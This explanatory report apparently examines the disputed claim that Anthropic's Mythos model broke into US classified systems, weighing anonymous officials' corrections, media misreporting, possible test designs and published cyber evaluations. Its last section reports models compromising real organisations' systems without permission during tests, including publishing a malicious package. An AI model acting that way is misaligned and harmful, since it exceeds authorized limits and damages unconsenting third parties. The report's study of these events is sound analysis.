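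Of those who corrected the claim, only Joshi said that Warner had made a mistake, and he did not explain what it was. One possibility is that Warner missed that Rudd was describing a test, and believed that Mythos had got into secret networks without permission. Joshi's wording suggests this, because he follows the confirmed phrase with "but" and then gives the authorized setting. Yet if the vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee had believed that an AI model had really broken into nearly every secret network, he would hardly have mentioned it in passing at a banking hearing.

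Alternatively, Warner may have known it was a test but misunderstood the result. Rudd might have told him that Mythos found serious flaws in hours, not weeks, and Warner might have changed "found flaws in" to "broke into". This explanation fits everything the two officials later said, but neither is reported to have given it.

Joshi's official confirmed only one part of Warner's sentence, the comparison of hours with weeks. The post does not show whether Rudd also said "broke into" or "almost all", so it is not proof that Rudd never made the larger claim. The official may have avoided the subject because the number of systems was secret, or Joshi may not have asked.

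The phrase "internal networks" is also ambiguous, because an agency's internal networks can include ordinary office systems as well as classified ones. Joshi did not say whether all the networks belonged to the NSA, so it remains unclear whose systems Warner meant by "our".

### The Associated Press account

The Associated Press published its story online shortly after 8 p.m. Washington time on 23 June. The reporter, Ben Finley, cited a US official who spoke on condition of anonymity. The official said that Anthropic had teamed up with US intelligence agencies through Project Glasswing to run tests with Mythos, and that the model had identified "certain vulnerabilities" in highly sensitive government systems within hours. But, the official added, this did not mean that Mythos "was able to exploit them within that time".

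The official was the first person with apparent knowledge of the test to distinguish finding flaws from using them. Warner's "broke into" implies that Mythos used a flaw, but the official confirmed only that it had found flaws.

The official cautioned against concluding that Mythos got in within hours, but did not rule out that it got in. The model might never have tried, might have tried and failed, or might have succeeded later. If it succeeded later, the official's statement would still be true, and Warner would have been wrong mainly about the timing. Constantin is similarly careful, noting only that the official did not say the model exploited the flaws within hours.

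"Certain vulnerabilities" is also vague. The official didn't say how many flaws or systems were involved, or how serious the flaws were. The phrase could describe a long list of minor configuration errors or a single flaw that gave access to everything. Warner's "almost all" therefore remains, as Joshi's official left it, neither publicly confirmed nor denied.

The Associated Press paraphrased the official throughout. An official briefed on the test would probably distinguish deliberately between identifying a flaw and exploiting it, but readers cannot tell whether the official chose those exact words or Finley condensed a longer explanation.

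Finley's story also leaves out the statement in Joshi's second post that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. Finley wrote that Warner had "briefly mentioned the testing" at the hearing, and quoted the senator's sentence without comment a few lines below the official's version. Readers can see that the two versions do not match, but must work out for themselves who was wrong.

The officials' accounts also differ in scope. Joshi's official spoke of the NSA's red teams and internal networks, whereas the Associated Press referred to "intelligence agencies" and "tests", both in the plural. There may have been a series of tests at several agencies, including the NSA. If so, Rudd, Warner and the two officials may not all have been describing the same test.

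| Correction | Whose word it is | What it asserts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi's first post, 21 June | Joshi's own judgement | The quotation was accurate, but a literal reading is a mistake; Mythos surely worked with other tools | Whether anyone authorized the test; what Mythos did |
| Joshi's second post, by 22 June | An unnamed US official | Warner misunderstood Rudd; Rudd did say "hours, not weeks"; red teams were testing internal networks | What Warner misunderstood; whether Rudd said "broke into" or "almost all" |
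| Associated Press, 23 June | An unnamed US official | Tests with Anthropic, through Glasswing, found certain flaws within hours | How many systems had flaws; whether anyone exploited them |

### How far to trust the unnamed officials

The claim about Mythos's speed has the widest support, since Warner and both officials agree that it did something notable within hours. Both officials also say the work was part of a sanctioned test, which fits earlier press reports that the NSA had the model and was trying it out. But only Joshi's official said that Warner had misunderstood, and only the Associated Press' official distinguished finding the flaws from exploiting them. People cite these two points most often against Warner, and each depends on the credibility of one official whose name and post are not public.

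The two officials could be the same person. Both journalists cited "a US official", who could work at the NSA, the Pentagon, the White House or elsewhere. They published within about two days of each other, and both sources mentioned Project Glasswing. That overlap is only weak evidence of a single source, because anyone who knew how the government had obtained Mythos would know about Glasswing. The differences in emphasis slightly suggest two sources. If Joshi's source had also spoken to the Associated Press, one might expect its story to mention the alleged misunderstanding, though Finley could have left it out.

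Two different people might still not be independent sources. When a story embarrasses a government, press offices often agree on a line that several officials then repeat to different reporters. In that case, the second account would show that the line was official but add no independent evidence about the test.

It is also unclear how Joshi's official knew what Rudd and Warner had said to each other. The official might have been in the room, or might have heard about the conversation from Rudd or his staff. In the second case, the correction, like the original claim, would rest on one person repeating what Rudd had said. Warner, unlike the official, gave his account under his own name. The official probably had better access to the details of the test, but Warner may be the better source on the wording of the conversation, since he took part in it and the official may not have.

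An agency in the NSA's position would have strong reasons to play down Warner's remark, whether or not it was true. The remark made the agency look bad at its job, and foreign spies would like to know that classified networks are full of usable holes. An official would probably have urged caution either way, so the fact that one did is not much evidence that Warner was wrong.

The details the officials conceded are stronger evidence for their account. Someone who only wanted to bury the story could have just called it false. Instead, Joshi's source confirmed that Rudd had said "hours, not weeks", and the Associated Press' source confirmed that a commercial AI model had found flaws in highly sensitive government systems. Neither admission makes the people who run those systems look good. But a partial admission can also make a denial more convincing, so these details support the officials'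 account without proving it.

Joshi's official also told him that the red teams had lost access to Mythos, which others could check. Defense One reported on 24 June, citing two people familiar with the matter, that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 and that some analysts had learned of this the previous Friday. The New York Times published details of the loss after Joshi's post. The official therefore seems to have had inside knowledge, unless the later reports came from the same person. But the official's statement may have been too sweeping, because one of Defense One's sources said that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions of the model under prior arrangements.

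That detail suggests the source may have had another motive, which was to help the red teams get Mythos back. An official who wanted this would have liked a story in which the model was a useful defensive tool that the administration's own directive had taken away, which is roughly what Joshi posted. An official who supported the directive might have preferred to leave Warner's frightening version uncorrected. Treating the correction as the NSA defending its reputation would therefore be too simple, particularly as neither journalist said the source worked there.

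Misrepresenting Warner would also have been risky, because he knew what he had heard from Rudd and his committee oversees the NSA. If an official had invented the misunderstanding, Warner could have said publicly that he stood by his account, without revealing anything about the networks. He does not appear to have done so. This makes the correction more credible, though a senator might also let an error pass to avoid a quarrel over a secret briefing.

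It is reasonable to accept that Mythos was used in an authorized test and found flaws quickly. Warner probably misunderstood, but this is less certain. Nobody has said enough in public to justify the stronger claim that Mythos did not break into anything.

### Silence from Warner, Rudd and the NSA

The NSA declined to comment in an email to the Associated Press, and an Anthropic spokesman also declined. The NSA's refusal is poor evidence for either version, because the agency had been unwilling to discuss whether it had the model at all and was unlikely to discuss what the model had found on secret networks. In April it did not answer Axios's questions about its use of Mythos, although its British counterparts had openly said that they had access through the UK's AI Security Institute.

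A short public statement from the NSA that it had confirmed no breach would still have helped. But reporters would then have asked what had happened instead, and an honest answer might have involved classified details. Anonymous officials could correct the story without committing any agency to a position or taking further questions.

Anthropic had its own reasons for caution. Confirming Warner's version would have embarrassed a government customer while the company was in a dispute with that government. To contradict it, Anthropic would have had to discuss a customer's secret test and perhaps make its own product sound less capable.

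Warner, Rudd and the NSA do not appear to have commented publicly on the remark since. Warner may have accepted the correction or been unable to say more about a classified conversation. Rudd could do most to settle the matter because he knows what his testers reported and what he told Warner.

Press accounts do not mention an editor's note on The Economist's briefing either. Both corrections associated with the magazine came from Joshi on X. Editors usually print corrections for factual errors, and the quotation itself was accurate, so they may have seen nothing to correct. But Joshi had publicly called the lack of caveats a mistake, and a note under the article would have reached later readers who never saw his posts.

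## How did news organisations report the claim and the correction?

Nearly all the articles that repeated Warner's claim on 21 and 22 June trace back to one paragraph in The Economist. None mentions watching the webcast of the hearing or asking the NSA for comment, so the dozen or so articles amount to a single piece of evidence. Coverage improved once officials began talking to journalists, but some outlets misreported the correction, as others had the claim.

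### Articles that repeated the claim

International Business Times UK had published an article online by 21 June. The text attributed the claim to Warner, named Rudd as his source and noted that no government agency had publicly confirmed it. The outlet had asked Anthropic for comment and received no reply. But the subheading began "NSA warns of Anthropic's AI model breaching US classified systems", although the NSA had issued no such warning.

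On 22 June, the blog Security Affairs published *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* (Paganini, 2026). The headline stated the claim as fact and did not attribute it to anyone. The article later called the material "unverified claims" and reproduced the Economist paragraph in full, so careful readers could see that a senator was repeating what a general had told him.

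Russian news sites reported the claim quickly. Lenta.ru's *Нейросеть взломала засекреченные данные Агентства национальной безопасности США* ("Neural network hacked classified data of the US National Security Agency", 2026) went online at 20:04 Moscow time on 21 June, and RT's *Economist* (2026) followed 68 minutes later. Their opening sentences are almost identical, and both describe Mythos as a "banned" model, so one site probably copied the other or both used the same text.

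Three more sites published the claim between 1 and 3 a.m. AiF's *Economist* (2026) and RIA Novosti's *СМИ* (2026) (Russian for "mass media") credited the magazine in their headlines. Life.ru's *Новейший искусственный интеллект взломал почти все секретные системы США за считаные часы* (2026) reported that the newest AI had hacked almost all secret US systems, and mentioned The Economist only below the headline. Lenta.ru ran the story again the same day as *Супермодель ИИ взломала почти все секретные системы Агентства нацбезопасности США* (2026), which calls Mythos an "AI supermodel".

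The Russian state outlets RT and RIA Novosti kept both Warner and Rudd when they translated the Economist sentence, so they attributed the claim better than several Western sites did. Lenta.ru named Warner but left out Rudd, so its readers could not tell that the senator was repeating something he had heard. RIA Novosti's page also opens with an AI-generated summary that presents the hack as fact. None of these articles mentioned a test.

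The Greek site To Manifesto left out Warner, the opposite of Lenta.ru's omission, and wrote that the head of the agency had reportedly spoken to The Economist himself.

Most of these outlets also described the systems as the NSA's, without noting that Warner had said "our classified systems" and had not specified whose they were.

### Articles that combined the claim with the test

By 22 June other outlets were adding that the break-in had happened during an authorized test. The officials who later spoke to Joshi and the Associated Press said the same. But four outlets each credited a different source for this information, and none of the attributions holds up.

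TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* attributed the description "authorized red-team exercise" to The Economist's account of what Rudd told Warner, though The Economist had not mentioned a test. The Bridge Chronicle attributed it to Warner, whose sentence did not mention one either. Tom's Hardware attributed it to Joshi's statement of 21 June, which did not discuss authorization. Chomsky's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, on the trade site Defence Industry Europe, cited only "available sources".

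The earliest known source for the authorized setting is the US official in Joshi's second post, which none of the four articles mentions. The outlets may have picked up the detail from social media or blogs, where people were already assuming it, and reported a good guess as fact.

The Bridge Chronicle at least made the source of the claim clear by putting the words "Claims US Senator" in its headline. Its text was weaker because it named none of the "several cybersecurity experts" who, it said, had warned against thinking that Mythos had independently hacked live networks. No official has said publicly whether the networks in the test were live.

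Tom's Hardware also embellished Joshi's caveats, turning "other tools" into "other defensive tools" and "very particular conditions" into "highly specific simulated environmental conditions". The word "simulated" implies that Mythos attacked a mock-up, which Joshi had not suggested.

### Reports of the correction

International Business Times UK changed its account within about a day. By 22 June it had published a second article, with a headline beginning "Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims". The article named only one reporter, Joshi. The first article carries no update, so its readers would not have learned of the second from it.

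In the second article, IBTimes UK added "during authorised testing" to its account of what Rudd had told Warner, without giving a source. It also reported that Joshi said the line had been "stripped of crucial context" on social media, which made it sound as if the problem began only after The Economist had published. But in the part of the post that Straight Arrow quotes, Joshi blamed himself for leaving out caveats.

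Straight Arrow then debunked the second-hand claim in "No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened". The piece cites the International Business Times article for its key statement, that Warner was describing an internal test, but that article gives no source for the statement. Straight Arrow's conclusion was sound, but Joshi's second post would have supported it much better.

The Associated Press did original reporting, and its story spread quickly through subscribing outlets. The Bangor Daily News in Maine had it online at 8:13 p.m. Washington time on 23 June. Forty-one minutes later, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA had a story online under the same Associated Press headline. Subscribers usually print agency copy unchanged, so the careful wording mostly survived, including the distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them.

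Reuters summarised the Associated Press report and sought further comment. The Standard's *Anthropics Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems AP reports*, apparently an early version of the Reuters story, reported that the White House, Anthropic and the Defense Department had not responded. The version that Pakistan's Express Tribune ran on 25 June reported that the department had referred questions to the NSA.

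Newspapers sometimes made accurate agency copy misleading with their own additions. The Express Tribune ran Reuters' summary of the Associated Press story under a subheading that began "NSA chief says Mythos 'broke into almost all of our classified systems'". Reuters' text, a few lines below, correctly presented this as Warner's account of what Rudd had told him. iTnews used a better subheading for *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems*, noting that it was unclear whether anyone could immediately exploit the flaws.

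In Russia, Vedomosti's *AP* (2026) reported on 24 June that Mythos had "found vulnerabilities" in classified US systems. Russian readers could therefore read this milder version, though in a different outlet from those that had reported a hack.

Constantin's article in The Next Web the same day was one of the most careful accounts. It attributes the finding to a single unnamed official, but goes slightly too far in stating that "there is no claim that any real system was compromised". Warner's sentence, quoted further down in the article, is such a claim if taken at face value.

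The old wording also continued to appear after the Associated Press report. About sixteen hours later, the technology site Gizmodo published *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (Wright, 2026), with the subheading "That's not the whole story, though." Wright partly corrected the headline by linking to the Associated Press and writing that the NSA had found flaws in its own systems, but then asked what hope others had if Mythos could hack such an agency.

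The table sets out how the main articles presented the story.

| Article | Online | What the headline claims | Whom the headline credits | Authorized or controlled test in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Business Times UK, first article | By 21 June | Mythos "cracked" almost all US classified systems | NSA chief, "reportedly" | Only hinted at |
| Lenta.ru, first article | 21 June | Neural network hacked NSA data | Nobody | No |
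| RT | 21 June | Anthropic's model hacked NSA systems | The Economist | No |
| RIA Novosti | 22 June | Mythos was able to hack NSA systems | The Economist | No |
| Paganini | 22 June | Mythos "broke into" almost all NSA classified systems | Nobody | No |
| TechSpot | 22 June | Mythos "reportedly cracked" NSA systems | Nobody | Yes |
| Tom's Hardware | 22 June | Mythos "reportedly breached" almost all NSA systems | An unnamed report | Yes |
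| Chomsky | By 22 June | Mythos 5 "penetrates" NSA systems | Nobody | Yes |
| The Bridge Chronicle | By 22 June | Mythos "breached" almost all classified systems | A US senator | Yes |
| IBTimes UK, second article | By 22 June | Reporters "debunk" the breach claims | Reporters | Yes |
| Associated Press | 23 June | Mythos "found vulnerabilities" | An official | Yes |
| Constantin | 24 June | Mythos "found flaws" | Nobody | Yes |

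Until 23 June, every headline in the table that described what Mythos did used a word meaning that it got into the systems. The Associated Press replaced that wording with "found vulnerabilities", and most later headlines followed it. Tom's Hardware and Chomsky had both mentioned tests in their headlines but still used "breached" and "penetrates".

Few of the early articles appear to have been updated with the correction. International Business Times UK's first article and those in Security Affairs, Tom's Hardware and Defence Industry Europe have no note about what the officials said.

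### Errors in the details

Warner made the remark at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, according to the official notice and the Associated Press, but Paganini placed it at an Intelligence Committee hearing and TechSpot called the occasion a "briefing". The Economist's paragraph gave the date and described Warner as vice-chair of the Intelligence Committee but did not name the hearing, so reporters who did not look it up probably inferred the setting from his title. The error made the remark look weightier, because an Intelligence Committee session on the subject would probably have involved prepared evidence and informed colleagues. Reuters avoided the error by writing only "a congressional hearing".

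Several outlets also called the remark "Senate testimony", which suggests a witness answering questions, but Warner was a member of the committee holding the hearing. TechSpot referred to "the Rudd testimony", although Rudd did not appear.

Tom's Hardware reported that the test took place on 11 June, the day Warner made his remark. The hearing was in the morning, so the testers would have had to finish their work and report to Rudd, and Rudd to tell Warner, before Warner spoke.

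Chomsky named Mythos 5 as the model tested. That is unlikely, because Mythos 5 was two days old at the time of the hearing and, according to Chomsky's article, government specialists had been using Mythos since April. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* named Mythos Preview, which fits the dates much better, but the Associated Press report it relied on refers only to "the company's Mythos model". Even a debunking article, *Mythos NSA Hack Claim Goes Viral* from the cryptocurrency site Yellow, called Mythos "three-day-old", although Anthropic had announced it in April.

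TechRadar's article, published on 24 June, also revived the idea of an NSA confirmation. Its summary said Warner had testified that the "NSA confirmed" that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in nearly all classified systems. Warner had not used the word "confirmed", and the NSA had declined to comment to the Associated Press. A line under the headline went further and attributed the confirmation to the US government as a whole, though one official speaking anonymously does not amount to government confirmation.

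The same sentence in TechRadar also combined Warner's "almost all" with the official's "identified vulnerabilities" to make a new claim. Warner had spoken of breaking in, and the official had not said how many systems had flaws. The new claim could be true, but no source in the story had made it, and TechRadar presented it as a summary of the evidence. Further down, the article reports the two statements separately and correctly.

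Other outlets altered the wording of the correction. MITSMR Middle East's *Anthropic's Mythos Finds Critical Flaws in Classified US Systems* described the official's "certain vulnerabilities" as critical. In computer security "critical" is normally the highest severity rating, and the Associated Press had given no rating. On 29 June IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), which warned against exaggeration, slightly misquoted Warner as saying "not just within weeks, but within hours".

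### What careful reporting looked like

The most useful practice was to name everyone who had passed the claim on. Reuters did this in one sentence, reporting that Warner said Rudd had told him that Mythos "broke into" the systems. Readers could see that the claim was second-hand and depended on Warner's memory of what Rudd had said.

Asking the NSA for comment was also worthwhile, even though the agency was unlikely to answer. The Associated Press emailed it and printed its refusal to comment, and anyone who repeated the claim on 21 or 22 June could have sent the same email. Readers who see that refusal next to Warner's claim cannot easily believe "NSA confirms".

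It was harder for reporters to separate finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them, because no official had publicly drawn that distinction for this test until 23 June. They could still have asked what "broke into" meant, since Anthropic had already distinguished the two steps in its own publications about Mythos.

The Associated Press did all three, though it had two more days than the sites that published first. It left out the alleged misunderstanding that Joshi had already reported.

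### The case for running the quote early

Outlets that published the quote before the correction have a reasonable defence. The vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee had made a serious statement about national security at a public hearing, and had named the office of the person who told him. Voters are entitled to know what a senior senator says on that subject, even if he turns out to be wrong. The press routinely reports politicians' statements that it cannot verify, and attributes them so that readers know who made them.

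Newspapers that waited for proof might also never have got it, because neither the NSA nor Anthropic would discuss the test. If newspapers reported only what agencies like the NSA confirmed, those agencies could suppress a story by staying silent. Without the publicity, the officials might never have spoken to Joshi or the Associated Press.

This defence works well for the text of International Business Times UK's first article, which named both men and admitted that the claim was unconfirmed, but less well for Paganini's and Lenta.ru's headlines, which did not attribute the claim to anyone. Readers often see only a headline, in a search result or a shared link, so an attribution in the fifth paragraph does not make up for a headline without one.

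Outlets also had little reason to hurry. By 21 June, Warner's remark was ten days old and the Economist article a week old, so an outlet could have spent a few hours finding the webcast and contacting the NSA without losing an exclusive. If it had waited one more day, it could probably have included Joshi's second post.

### Fact-checks and later repetition

The established fact-checking organisations do not appear to have published a verdict on the claim. The nearest equivalent is Straight Arrow's article, but the NewsGuard editor's quoted remarks do not address the evidence about the test. The "NSA confirms" claim was easy to reject, but a formal fact-check of Warner's own sentence would have been difficult because it would have depended on anonymous officials and classified results.

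Few news articles published after July seem to repeat the uncorrected claim. It remains mainly on pages that nobody has updated. In late November, the OECD's AI incident monitor still had an entry headed "Anthropic AI Models Implicated in NSA System Breach". An automated explanation lower on the page classifies the event as a potential hazard, not an incident, because it was "a controlled test and no harm has occurred". The software may have drawn the headline and the explanation from different news articles, one published before the correction and one after.

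## What is known about the test itself?

Almost everything publicly known about the test comes from the unnamed officials who spoke to Joshi and the Associated Press. They said little more than that US intelligence agencies and Anthropic used Mythos to test highly sensitive government systems and found certain flaws within hours. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic has published the findings, so most accounts of how the test worked are guesswork.

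### What remains secret

No official has said when the test took place. Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April and Warner spoke on 11 June, so if the testing went through Glasswing, the part Rudd described happened between those dates. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* suggests an early date. It reports that the NSA was one of the original 40 organisations with access and used Mythos on its own systems before moving on to Microsoft's, which it was testing by the end of April. The original Axios story claimed less, and even if the NSA did start with its own systems, those may not have been classified.

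The dates suggest that the model was Mythos Preview, which had more than one version. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version from a much stronger one that Glasswing members received in April. The agencies probably used the stronger version, since they had access through Glasswing.

The officials did not disclose the number of systems, the severity of the flaws, whether anyone ever exploited them, or how much people helped Mythos. Testers might have given Mythos a target and left it to work, or they might have chosen every step and used the model as an assistant. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Engineers Deploy Inside NSA to Run Mythos Cyber AI* summarises a Financial Times story about Anthropic engineers at the NSA, but no report connects those engineers with the classified test. If they took part, the result would be weaker evidence of what a less expert user could do with the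 same model.

### How the testers may have set it up

Outsiders have suggested several ways the test could have worked, but no official has confirmed any of them. In each, someone on the government's side gives Mythos something an outside attacker would first have to obtain.

David Dalrymple, an AI researcher known as davidad, and Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, have suggested that Mythos read the source code of software used on classified systems. In that case, the model would not have accessed a classified network. The "hours" would be the time between receiving the code and reporting flaws, possibly before anyone had checked that the flaws were real.

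This reading fits the Associated Press account well because its official spoke only of finding vulnerabilities. It also matches what Glasswing members normally do with Mythos and would have been easy to arrange. Another part of the government later did something similar. iTnews' *US cyber agency using Mythos to audit government code* (2026) reported in July that a US cyber agency was scanning code repositories with the model. The reading fits Joshi's account less well, since it would be odd to describe reviewing code as testing the security of internal networks.

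If Mythos only read code, an outside attacker with the same code and a similar model could probably find the same flaws, but would still have no way to reach a sealed network. The more immediate danger would be to companies that run the same products on machines connected to the internet.

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, has suggested that Mythos attacked replicas of classified networks, which engineers would have built with the same software and settings but no secrets. "Hours" would then cover only the attack, not the time people spent building the replicas.

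Testing on a replica would explain why Warner said "broke into", because testers can let a model take over a copy without endangering anything. A cautious agency would also naturally choose a replica. But neither official is known to have mentioned copies, and the official cited by the Associated Press spoke of flaws in the government's actual systems. The more faithful the copy, the more a success would imply about a real attack. If it lacked the staff and software that watch a real network for intruders, Mythos would have had an easier job than a real attacker. Even a test on a perfect copy would show only what an intruder could do after getting into the real network.

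The testers may instead have given Mythos access to the real network at the start, for example by installing it on a computer inside and giving it an ordinary user's account. "Hours" would then be the time from that point until Mythos found flaws or, if the rules allowed it, took control of other machines.

The description from Joshi's official fits this arrangement best, since red teams commonly test internal networks from within. Constantin writes that intelligence agencies ran the model against "their own classified environments" and that the NSA had permission to keep using it on classified networks, but names no source for either statement. An attack could damage a live classified network, so the agencies might have let Mythos look for flaws but not exploit them. That would explain why the Associated Press' official was careful to distinguish finding flaws from exploiting them.

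If the test started inside the network, its result would mostly apply to attackers who already have access. A disloyal employee with a comparable model, or a foreign service that had smuggled software onto the network, might be able to get much further than the network's designers intended.

The officials' descriptions best fit a test run from inside, followed by one that involved reading source code. The case for replicas is weaker because it rests on what a prudent agency would do. The agencies may also have combined these methods, for example by looking for flaws in the code and then checking on a network whether an intruder could reach them.

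### What Mythos has done in other tests

Published tests cannot show which set-up the agencies used, but they help readers judge whether a result within hours is believable. The most useful come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which does not sell the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

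AISI also built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first exploration to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a language model processes, and Mythos was still improving when it reached the cap.

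The model at first failed on another range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the computers that run industrial equipment. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 (AISI, quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). According to The Decoder, Anthropic had also given this version to its partners.

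These results make it plausible that Mythos could take over machines on a network where testers had given it a starting point. They are weaker evidence about well-defended networks, because AISI's ranges had no staff defending them and no defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Classified networks are presumably well defended, though nobody outside the government knows how good their internal defences are.

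In a report cited by Epoch AI, the security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading AI models, including Mythos Preview, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. That is at least 17 times as fast, enough to turn two working weeks of human effort into about five hours. The figure is the company's own estimate and covers OpenAI's models as well, but it suggests that Rudd's "hours, not weeks" need not be an exaggeration.

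### Anthropic's results and the Glasswing counts

When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April, it said the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to Axios. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash any machine running it. Opus 4.6 had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, while Logan Graham of Anthropic said Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands".

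Anthropic also reported that the model reproduced known flaws and showed how to exploit them on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases. This is its score on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 old vulnerabilities. According to Epoch AI, the model gets a description of each flaw and must write code that makes the program crash. The score therefore measures skill at using a flaw that somebody has already pointed out, and is poor evidence of how quickly Mythos would find unknown flaws in an unfamiliar government system.

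The counts from Project Glasswing are better evidence of that. In its 22 May update, Anthropic reported that most of its roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software within a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

Anthropic gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as Mythos had estimated.

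If the model performed about as well on government systems, about 9 of every 100 flaws it rated as serious would be false alarms, and another 28 would be real but less serious. Neither official said whether people had checked the flaws found in the classified test before Rudd heard about them. A list that Mythos produced within hours could seem considerably more alarming than the same list after a few weeks of checking.

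Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data", because the project had found so many flaws and almost none had a patch. Anthropic's public tally supports his point about patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that, as of 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 97.

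Anthropic gives several reasons for the low number: most of the reports were recent, some developers fix flaws without announcing it, and the volunteers who maintain open-source software have more reports than they can handle. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. These explanations are plausible, and a flaw can be real even if it is patched slowly. Schneier's broader complaint, that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details, is harder to answer. Publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers, but until Anthropic can publish them, outsiders must rely on its totals. They know even less about the classified test, because nobody has released a total for it.

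Results also depend heavily on how thoroughly people have already searched the software. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had run several AI scanners on their code before trying Mythos. Epoch AI reports that Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mythos might have found many flaws in classified systems because it is exceptionally good, or because nobody had examined those systems closely for years, and the officials' accounts are compatible with both explanations.

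### Could another model have done the same?

Three days after Warner spoke, more than 100 security experts urged the government in an open letter to lift the export-control directive. They wrote that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into working attacks, but "not uniquely good" at it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, led the group, according to SC Media. The Associated Press reports that the signatories included people from Adobe and Nvidia, and that many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits.

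The signatories had a reason to make this argument, because a ban on Mythos makes less sense if attackers can get similar help elsewhere. But many of them do this work for a living, and independent evidence partly supports them, at least on finding flaws. Epoch AI found that publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. That surge could reflect Mythos's skill or the sudden rise in spending that Project Glasswing brought to the search. The startup AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to advertise Mythos.

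The evidence that Mythos stood out is much stronger for exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test this skill, and estimated that the version of Mythos Preview given to Glasswing members was seven months ahead of the trend, though the uncertainty is wide, from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out soon afterwards, was about three months ahead. Some people had called the two models equal, which Epoch AI attributes partly to tests of the weaker early version of Mythos. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) also call Mythos's ability to develop exploits a "step-change". They say they were most worried by its ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack.

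Mythos 5 did only modestly better than Mythos Preview on the security company Irregular's benchmark of complete attacks. It succeeded in 36.7% of attempts, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to figures that Epoch AI collected in June.

How much Mythos itself mattered depends on what happened in the test. If it only found flaws, several other models available by June might have produced a similar list, perhaps with more false alarms, and the result would mainly be a warning about the government's systems. If Mythos also broke in, as Warner said, the choice of model probably mattered much more.

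### Why the later intrusions were different

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered real computer systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that the company discovered this after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model compromised systems belonging to three organisations. Two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic contacted them.

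Anthropic had been running capture-the-flag exercises with Irregular. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the companies had left the test environment connected. Opus 4.7 broke into the website of a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before going offline about an hour later. The research model broke into a company's application, then recognised that it had gone outside the exercise and stopped.

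By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that month, the company judged that its models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The incidents confirm that Claude models can break into some live systems on the internet. They don't help much in judging the classified test, because the models needed only basic techniques, according to Axios, and a classified network would not be reachable from the internet.

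Unlike the classified test, these intrusions happened without the owners' consent. The intelligence agencies took part in testing the government's own systems, so people responsible for those systems could decide what Mythos was allowed to do and accept the risk. The three organisations did not know that a test was under way. Anthropic and Irregular could authorize an attack on their own practice machines, but they had no right to authorize one on a stranger's website. The models' instructions described everything in reach as part of a simulation, which affects how much blame the models or their makers deserve but did not make the intrusions authorized. Authorization also doesn't depend on how far an attack gets. Mythos could have taken over every classified system in the test without making an unauthorized intrusion, as long as it stayed within the limits the agencies had set.

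## Did the test lead to the ban on foreign access to Mythos?

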